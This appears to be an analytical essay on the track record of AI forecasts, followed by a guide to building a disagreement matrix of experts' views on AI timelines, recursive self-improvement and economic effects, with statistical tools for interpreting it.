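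Those scores understate the panel's error about the speed of progress, because the proof came 14 years before the deadline. The median expert had given the same achievement only a 10% chance of happening by 2027, which scores 0.81.

Small differences in wording also matter. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Because Alpöge worked with Claude, the proof could count for LEAP's question but not for this one. In mid-2026, the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, posted by Metaculus user isinlor in 2020, is about the solver rather than the date. Forecasters put the chance at 38% in November 2025, a year before the proof.

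Specialists in AI progress were also surprised by how much AI was speeding up research. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. His forecast is well below the estimate of 1.7, but METR would not be surprised if overall progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that smaller increase, it would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.23, which is within Greenblatt's range.

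Evidence that a forecaster underestimates the pace of AI progress is clearer when successive models exceed his expectations. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were significantly better than he had expected. He treated this as a modest surprise, since some models are bound to be large improvements. Opus 4.6 then exceeded his revised expectations too.

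### Forecasts that were too fast

AI Futures Project graded its own *AI 2027* scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which concludes that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, while its revenue was slightly ahead, at $20 billion a year against a forecast of $18 billion. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives an average pace of 75% instead of 65%, though seven of them are about computing power.

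By late 2026, AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario, by the project's own estimate, but the length of tasks AI could reliably complete was far behind. The scenario implied an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. Naam derives a figure of under nine hours from benchmark scores, and he estimates 16 minutes for real tasks inside OpenAI. AI has apparently begun to speed up research well before it can reliably handle the long tasks that the forecasters expected to come first.

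*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* finds that some 2024 forecasts by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, were wrong. He expected secret algorithms to give American companies a lasting lead, but in mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind. Revenue also fell well short of the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched. The scorecard leaves his forecast of AGI by 2027 open.

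Company leaders' forecasts are harder to grade because so much depends on the exact wording:

| Forecast | Wording that matters | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months, and "essentially all" in twelve | Late, even at Anthropic |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI *could* eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years | Open until May 2030 |
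| Altman, January 2025 | Agents *may* "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Too hedged to score |
| Altman, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher by March 2028, as an internal goal | A target, not a forecast |

Amodei's coding forecast came closest to being clearly testable, though he didn't specify whose code he meant. Wiblin reports that Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code by mid-2026, so on the most favourable reading Amodei was right about the direction but at least nine months too early. He had also said that programmers would still need to specify what the code should do, so people who quoted him as predicting the end of programming as an occupation within a year misrepresented his forecast.

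Altman said that OpenAI might "totally fail" to reach its 2028 goal. Anthropic made a more definite prediction in March 2025, when it told the US government to expect "powerful AI", comparable to Nobel laureates in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6%. It gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but called for a more precise definition and intermediate predictions that people could check sooner. The same changes would improve other leaders' forecasts. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives their range for human-level AI as 2026 to 2029, so the earliest dates have almost passed.

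In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known forecast about a single occupation. He said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. His technical claim was at best partly right, since AI now matches or outperforms radiologists at certain narrow tasks, such as detecting particular findings or screening mammograms, but often only in test conditions. His advice to stop training radiologists was bad, because hospitals still employ them and they do much more than read images.

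### Karpathy's reversal and Marcus's bet

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that this would be the decade of agents rather than the year. He called existing agents "slop" and thought they would take about ten years to work properly. FutureSearch (2025), which had contributed a slower forecast to *AI 2027*, quoted him to support its view that coding agents would take longer than the other forecasters expected.

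By the end of December he had changed his mind about coding agents. Wiblin quotes him as saying "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer" and comparing the new tools to an earthquake in the profession. He had greatly misjudged how soon agents would be useful for programming. But his October forecast was about something like an employee who could learn on the job and do most kinds of office work, so this error doesn't refute all of it. He had based his October opinion partly on agents' poor performance on a project of his own, so the episode also shows how quickly an expert's hands-on experience can go out of date.

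Gary Marcus publishes numbered predictions each year, so his forecasts are easier to check than those of most critics. For 2025 he predicted that AGI would not arrive and that companies would hype agents that remained unreliable outside narrow uses. The AGI prediction was right, but so few people disagreed with it that it is weak evidence of his skill. The agent prediction held until coding agents improved sharply in the last weeks of the year. He can argue that it still holds because coding is a narrow use, although coding turned out to be a very valuable one. In his 2026 predictions, he again said AGI would not arrive, either that year or in 2027.

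Gary Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is a better test because they disagreed about the outcome. Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following a new film, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to charity, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000.

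At those odds, Brundage needed to be at least 91% confident (10/11) to expect to come out ahead, while Marcus needed to believe only that there was at least a 9% chance that AI would fall short. The terms are therefore much stronger evidence of Brundage's confidence than of Marcus's scepticism.

Marcus still has a good chance of winning his bet with Brundage, even after a year in which AI did far better at mathematics than his writing had led people to expect. Two of the tasks are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and screenplays worthy of an Oscar, with little or no human help. In November 2026, thezvi judged that AI was still "remarkably bad" at writing. If AI fails both, it must succeed at all the other tasks for Brundage to win.

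### Good forecasts of benchmarks, poor forecasts of effects

A survey by AI Digest gives a broader test than any one person's record. At the start of 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI progress. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened:

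| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts' reference solutions score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
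| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks but underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, which gave combined revenue as $4.7 billion when it was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But even if they had started from the correct figure and assumed revenue would triple, which was at the high end of the growth rates they mentioned, their forecast would have been too low, at $19.2 billion. They also expected more than three times as much public concern as there was.

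Three other questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for models acting autonomously. All three ratings rose. The medians' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill.

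Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. One reason is that people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about what high scores will lead to. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, whose AGI forecasts were decades apart mainly because they disagreed about how much benchmarks reveal. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts would give neither of them much reason to adopt the other's date.

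Forecasting economic effects also requires knowing what customers will pay for, how quickly firms will reorganise and what regulators will allow. Revenue tests the first. LEAP's question about how many American work hours AI will assist tests the other two better, but its deadline is 2030.

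## How to build and read a disagreement matrix

Too few forecasts have come due for track records to settle whose view to trust. A matrix can at least show what each person has committed to, and where two people have never answered the same question. The one below puts four questions to twelve people:

- Can language models, trained by pretraining and reinforcement learning, reach human level at almost all mental work without a further breakthrough?
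- By when will AI be able to do most AI research on its own?
- Once it can, will progress keep speeding up without more chips or staff?
- How much will AI change output or employment, and how soon?

"Stated" means the person answered the question, and "conditional" means the answer depends on something the person named. "Silent" means none of the statements gathered for the matrix answers the question, though the person may have answered it elsewhere.

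| | Are present methods enough? | When can AI do most AI research? | Does the loop run away? | Economic effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Likely, if the scaling laws hold a year or two longer (conditional, June 2026) | Better than people at everything in perhaps one to two years, maybe a little longer (stated, January 2026) | Self-improvement could outpace people's ability to control AI (stated, September 2026) | Half of entry-level office jobs could go in one to five years (stated, January 2026) |
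| Clark (Anthropic) | Silent | 60% chance by the end of 2028 that an AI can build its successor (stated, May 2026) | Silent | US GDP of $44 trillion by 2030 in an extreme scenario (conditional, October 2026) |
| Altman (OpenAI) | OpenAI knows how to build AGI (stated, January 2025) | Silent | Silent | Agents may change companies' output in 2025 (stated, January 2025) |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | One or two breakthroughs may be missing (stated, January 2026) | AGI in two to three years (stated, October 2026) | Unknown whether the loop can fully close (stated, January 2026) | Ten times the industrial revolution at ten times the speed, once AGI arrives (conditional, May 2026) |
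| LeCun (AMI Labs) | No, training on text alone will never do it (stated, January 2026) | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Sutton | No, language models are a dead end (stated, September 2025) | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Marcus | No, AI also needs symbolic rules (stated, 2025) | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) | Silent | Probably in 2027, unless developers slow down (conditional, November 2026) | Above 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 (stated, November 2026) | Silent |
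| Erdil (Mechanize) | Several obstacles remain, some not yet visible (stated, early 2025) | Full automation, median 2040 (stated, November 2026) | About 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 (stated, November 2026) | US growth above 5% a year in 30 to 35 years (stated, early 2025) |
| Naam | Silent | At some point (stated, September 2026) | No, without a major conceptual breakthrough (conditional, September 2026) | Silent |
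| Narayanan (Princeton) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Over decades (stated, April 2025), at a pace set by organisations (stated, November 2026) |
| Acemoglu (MIT) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Productivity up by about 0.7% over ten years (stated, 2025) |

Almost half of the 48 cells contain no answer, and only Amodei, Hassabis and Erdil answer all four questions. In 21 of the 66 possible pairs, the two people answer none of the same questions. LeCun and Kokotajlo are one such pair, although most readers would place them at opposite ends of the debate.

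### Filling a cell

The compiler should fix the wording of each question before looking for answers, because it is easy to bend a question to fit a good quotation. For example, the question in the third column is what would happen with a fixed stock of chips. Altman believes that the singularity has arrived, Marcus says it won't come this decade, and Clark told an audience in October that "the singularity is here". These look like answers about a runaway loop, but Altman's and Marcus's remarks don't settle what would happen with fixed chips. Neither does Clark's account in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), where he describes a loop in which discoveries improve infrastructure and better infrastructure makes better AI possible. The compiler should therefore record no answer for any of the three in that column.

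Each cell should keep the person's own words, including "could" and "may". Clark's $44 trillion comes from an extreme scenario that Anthropic's economists modelled. Reaching it from $30.77 trillion would take growth of about 9% a year for four years. The headline on that article presented the scenario as something Clark "sees" happening. Without the word "conditional", his cell would wrongly attribute to him one of the boldest economic forecasts in the table.

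The same rule excludes other people's summaries. Mint's *Future of AI* divides experts into two camps and puts LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng in the one that thinks AGI is far off and fears of mass job losses are overstated. LeCun may well believe both, but a journalist's description of a camp isn't a statement by LeCun about jobs. Strong statements on other topics don't count either. In October he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Amodei "deluded", according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, but extinction isn't one of the four questions.

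A company's position shouldn't fill an employee's cell either. Anthropic writes that AI able to design its own successor is "not there yet" and not inevitable, but a compiler can't infer from that what odds Clark or Amodei would give. Altman's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a goal rather than a forecast, so it leaves his second cell blank.

Sometimes a person answers a broader question than the one in the column. An AI that is better than people at everything is also better at AI research, so Amodei's date for the broader achievement is also his latest date for the narrower one. The same goes for Hassabis's AGI and Erdil's full automation. But ruling out the broader achievement by some date doesn't rule out the narrower one. Marcus rules out AGI this decade, but AI research could be automated years before AGI, so his second cell has no answer.

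The date should be the day the person spoke. Amodei's warning that AI could bring high growth and high unemployment at the same time appeared in a video released on 16 May 2026, but the interview took place in January, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (*Anthropic CEO警告：AI将导致高GDP增长与高失业率并存的社会新常态*, 2026). Dating the warning to May would wrongly imply that he had seen the model releases of the intervening four months. Similarly, a talk in which Marcus said that the scaling trend was already fading went online in March 2026, but R&D World dates it to October 2025, before coding agents improved sharply.

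Even with these rules, two careful people will sometimes fill a cell differently. They should therefore work separately and compare results before discussing them. Raw agreement flatters them, because two coders who marked cells at random would still match quite often. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The table has 20 stated cells, 5 conditional and 23 silent. Two coders who assigned marks at random in those proportions would agree on about 41% of cells. If they instead agreed on 40 of the 48, or 83%, kappa would be (0.83 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.72. That is respectable, but the eight cells on which they differ are more useful than the score. If most were in the third column, that column's question would need rewording.

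### Counting, averaging and taking the middle

Counting the rows of a matrix doesn't show how common a view is among researchers, because the count depends on who is included. Of the seven people who answer the first question, LeCun, Sutton, Marcus and Erdil doubt that present methods are enough, while Altman and, conditionally, Amodei think they are. That is four to two, with Hassabis in between. The count would be two to four if Sutton and Marcus were replaced with two equally prominent people, Greg Brockman, who thinks it "extremely clear" that AGI is coming within a couple of years, and Shane Legg, who sees no fundamental obstacle. A matrix of famous names will also usually have too few people in the middle, because editors and conference organisers like a contrast, which helps people with firm views become prominent. Estimating the share of researchers who hold a view requires a survey,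 though surveys have their own problems with wording and response.

Averaging has a different problem. If six people expect an event in 2028 and six expect it in 2044, the average is 2036, a date that none of them gave. Suppose a government is considering a retraining programme that will take until 2033 to build. Based on the average, the programme would be ready three years early. But it would be five years late if the first six people are right, and eleven years early if the others are.

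Much the same is true of the real dates in the second column. Four people give dates between 2027 and 2029, Erdil gives 2040, and the average falls in 2030. The average also mixes different kinds of estimate (a median, a 60% chance and a "perhaps") for four or five different events.

The median is no more reliable. With six people at 2028 and six at 2044, it is again 2036, by the usual convention of averaging the two middle values. A thirteenth person would move it to 2028 or 2044, depending on which year they expect, so the compiler's choice of whom to add can change the result by 16 years.

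An AlgeriaTech article turns the middle row into advice. After comparing Amodei, Hassabis and LeCun at Davos, it recommends planning for Hassabis's date, four to five years away, as "the moderate scenario". Hassabis is moderate there only because the other two are Amodei and LeCun. Next to Kokotajlo and Amodei, he would have been the cautious one. He has since moved to two or three years, so a reader who chose his row because it was moderate would now have to adopt his new date or explain why not. The article also advises Algeria not to bet its strategy on any single timeline, which is much better advice, because a plan that does tolerably well in both 2028 and 2044 may be very different from the best plan for the midpoint, 2036.

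### When agreement is worth less than it looks

Twelve people who agree are not twelve independent pieces of evidence if they all read the same things. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. If *n* people's errors have the same spread, and any two have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as precise as the average of this many independent people:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

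| Correlation between errors | 12 people count as | 24 people count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, no number of forecasters would count as more than two independent ones. The 0.5 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation for AI forecasters, but a high correlation could come from relying on the same evidence. Within weeks in November, Cotra, Davidson, Mowshowitz and Kokotajlo's team all wrote about the same METR report on the same company, and several of them changed their forecasts because of it. If METR's estimate is too high, those forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

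The formula is about errors, so people who agree because the evidence is overwhelming don't count for less. Nor does it justify ignoring someone who reached a familiar conclusion in a new way. A compiler who wants more independent evidence should look for people who rely on different data, such as hiring records or laboratory experiments, before adding more who follow the same charts.

People can also agree for incompatible reasons. LeCun, Sutton and Marcus all say that language models fall short, but they make three different arguments. LeCun wants a model of the physical world, Sutton wants a system that keeps learning from the consequences of its own actions, and Marcus wants symbolic rules. According to The Decoder, LeCun gave another reason in May, that intelligence shows itself in solving new problems without prior training. The same article quotes Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's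 Gemini programme, as saying that seven years ago he would probably have called today's models AGI, but that they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

Some of these diagnoses could be right together, since a system might need both a world model and continual learning. But if one remedy turned out to be enough on its own, the people who had insisted on the others would have been right that something was missing but wrong about what it was. A separate column for "what is missing" would make this visible.

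Agreement about a date can be just as superficial. In January 2026, Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away and, that same week, stood by his estimate of a 50% chance that it would arrive this decade. Marcus wrote that he was "100% with" Hassabis, but added that AGI would not arrive this decade.

### Old cells

A matrix goes out of date one cell at a time, so outdated entries are harder to notice. On 12 October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) presented a revision from January as Kokotajlo's current view. But Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to earlier dates in April, and he did so again within weeks of the article. A reader who filled in his cell from that headline would have put him among the cautious forecasters.

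A row can also mix old and new statements. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040, but his economic cell dates from early 2025 and puts US growth above 5% only in about 2055 to 2060. The economic forecast probably belongs with his older view, in which AI able to do any remote job was about 30 years away, though he might believe that growth will lag automation by 15 years or more. The cell should stay as it is until he gives a new answer, but readers should not base an argument on the gap between the two dates.

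Altman's economic cell is out of date because 2025 is over. Amodei's and Hassabis's remarks at Davos are less than a year old, but the time horizon of the best public models has grown about fivefold since then. The earlier entries are still worth keeping in a separate history, because the direction in which someone's views have moved is evidence of how they respond to events.

### A process that seeks agreement

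Governments have also tried the opposite approach, in which experts with different views write one document. The best-known example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 30 people wrote. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A full draft then went to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups, and a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers took up comments "where appropriate", and Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the text.

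Several people who disagree in the matrix took part. Acemoglu, Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton were senior advisers, and Tom Davidson and Sayash Kapoor were among the writers. Their participation doesn't show what any of them thinks, because the disclaimer says that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual involved, including Bengio.

The founding rules allowed named dissent. *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out the principles and procedures for the first edition and its interim version, required the chair and secretariat to seek consensus on the panel. If they failed, the chair would decide. Members who still disagreed with the near-final text could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. At least one member did so. An annex of differing views in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim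 Report)* (2024) records the Irish panel member's complaint that the tone was "excessively negative".

The 2026 edition's table of contents lists no such annex. The report covers disagreements by topic in the main text, without naming who holds each view. It notes that some experts expect current training techniques to plateau, while others expect AI to speed up progress by contributing to AI research. It then gives four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, ranging from stalled progress to AI that matches or surpasses people at mental work. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible and report "little expert consensus" about which is most likely.

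Almost anyone in the matrix could agree with that, because it rules out so little. The findings that contributors agreed on are more informative: capabilities had improved faster than many experts anticipated, evidence for several risks had grown, and the methods for managing those risks were improving but insufficient. A matrix can't establish shared findings like these, because the people in it haven't read and negotiated each other's wording. But it can record individual forecasts that the agreed text leaves out, such as Acemoglu's expectation of less than 1% extra productivity in a decade.

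The text goes out of date during negotiation. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025. It gives a doubling time of about seven months for the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and METR's latest figure is about half that.

Two agreed documents may also be less independent than they look. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) followed in July. It describes itself as a broad consensus and says no member is expected to endorse every point. Bengio co-chairs that panel too, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf worked on both documents, and both rely on measurements of how fast the length of software tasks AI can complete is growing. The second is therefore more an update by an overlapping group than a separate confirmation.

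### Jobs, shares and inside knowledge

At least six of the twelve people in the matrix run or help to run AI companies. It would be wrong to discard their answers, and just as wrong to give them extra weight because they have seen unreleased models. A statement is evidence to the extent that the speaker would have said something else if the facts were different:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if it is true / chance of the statement if it is false)

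Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will be able to do most AI research by the end of 2028, and a chief executive then says that it will. The reader estimates that the executive would say this 90% of the time if it were true and, because he needs investors, 60% of the time if it were false. He is therefore 1.5 times as likely to say it if it is true, so the reader should move only from 50% to 60%.

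If the same chief executive said that it would *not* happen, the reader should move much further, which is why admissions against interest deserve attention. Under the same assumptions, he would say this 10% of the time if the forecast were true and 40% of the time if it were false, so the reader's estimate should fall from 50% to 20%.

Inside knowledge can make the claim stronger evidence. If the chief executive had seen models that nobody else had, and was candid enough to make the claim only 20% of the time when it was false, the ratio would be 4.5 and the reader should move to 82%. But the same job supplies both the knowledge and the motive, so an outsider usually can't tell a ratio of 1.5 from one of 4.5 until the models come out.

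The weight should also vary by column. Amodei and Hassabis see how much research their own agents do, which gives them evidence on the second question that Acemoglu can't get. They have no comparable advantage on the fourth question, which depends on hospitals, regulators and customers. Acemoglu's professional knowledge helps on the fourth question but hardly at all on the second.

Owning shares can bias a person towards a "no" as well as a "yes". AMI Labs was seeking a valuation of $3.5 billion before its launch, according to AlgeriaTech, and the case for it is much stronger if LeCun's first cell is right. Readers can check for bias by asking whether an opinion changed when the financial interest did, and whether the opinion helps the business at all. LeCun held his opinion long before his company existed. Erdil's company would benefit from an early date, yet he gives the latest date in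 the second column.

It isn't always clear which way someone's interests would bias their claims. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models* reports that Amodei's September essay calling for a slower pace warned of serious economic disruption but also said that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. A cynic can read either claim as advertising. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI soon backed the call, and the head of a cybersecurity firm replied that the companies "need to walk the talk", according to *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026). Such support is easy to give, and Altman's promise to give independent evaluators the same access as employees is better evidence of sincerity, because outsiders will be able to see whether he keeps it.

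Companies could make inside knowledge less of a problem by publishing more of it. Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης* describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of research tasks under light supervision. A version of Claude did the grading with an outside company's scoring system, and people checked the results. A developer's own model isn't an ideal judge, but Anthropic pointed out that any leading developer could regularly publish the same kind of figures using a public method. If several did, readers could rely less on guesses about who was candid.

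Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk in their reference list beside every paper that an AI company published or that mostly company staff wrote. The asterisk is a prompt to read the paper more closely and doesn't lower its standing. This is a good precedent for the matrix, where the company names beside people serve the same purpose. A fuller matrix would also show shareholdings and whether each answer rests on public evidence.

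### Finding where two people part

The best way to use a matrix is to pick two rows and read across until the answers diverge. Kokotajlo and Erdil are the most directly comparable pair in the table because they gave odds on the same event in the same discussion. Their answers diverge in the third column, possibly because Erdil's date in the second column is 13 years later than Kokotajlo's.

The next step is to look for an observation that would change one man's forecast. Someone should ask Erdil now which obstacle he expects to hold agents back once they can reliably complete month-long research projects. If agents reach that point and the obstacle doesn't appear, he has a reason to move his date earlier. Kokotajlo's forecast for 2027 already includes a test of this kind. For either observation, the two conditional forecasts used to measure a crux would show how much each man expects to change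 his forecast.

At Davos in January, Amodei and Hassabis seemed to differ mostly about dates, but Hassabis's latest date is now only a year or two after Amodei's. Their remaining disagreement is in the third column, where Hassabis doubted that the loop could fully close in fields that need physical experiments. Another coding record would be weak evidence about that. A better test is whether a model can choose and interpret laboratory experiments well enough to speed up a natural science, which would give Hassabis a reason to change his answer.

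We can't compare LeCun and Kokotajlo until somebody asks LeCun when AI will be able to do most AI research, and asks Kokotajlo whether language models can reach human level without a new idea. Their answers might conflict less than their reputations suggest. LeCun could accept that language models will automate much of AI research while denying that they understand the physical world.
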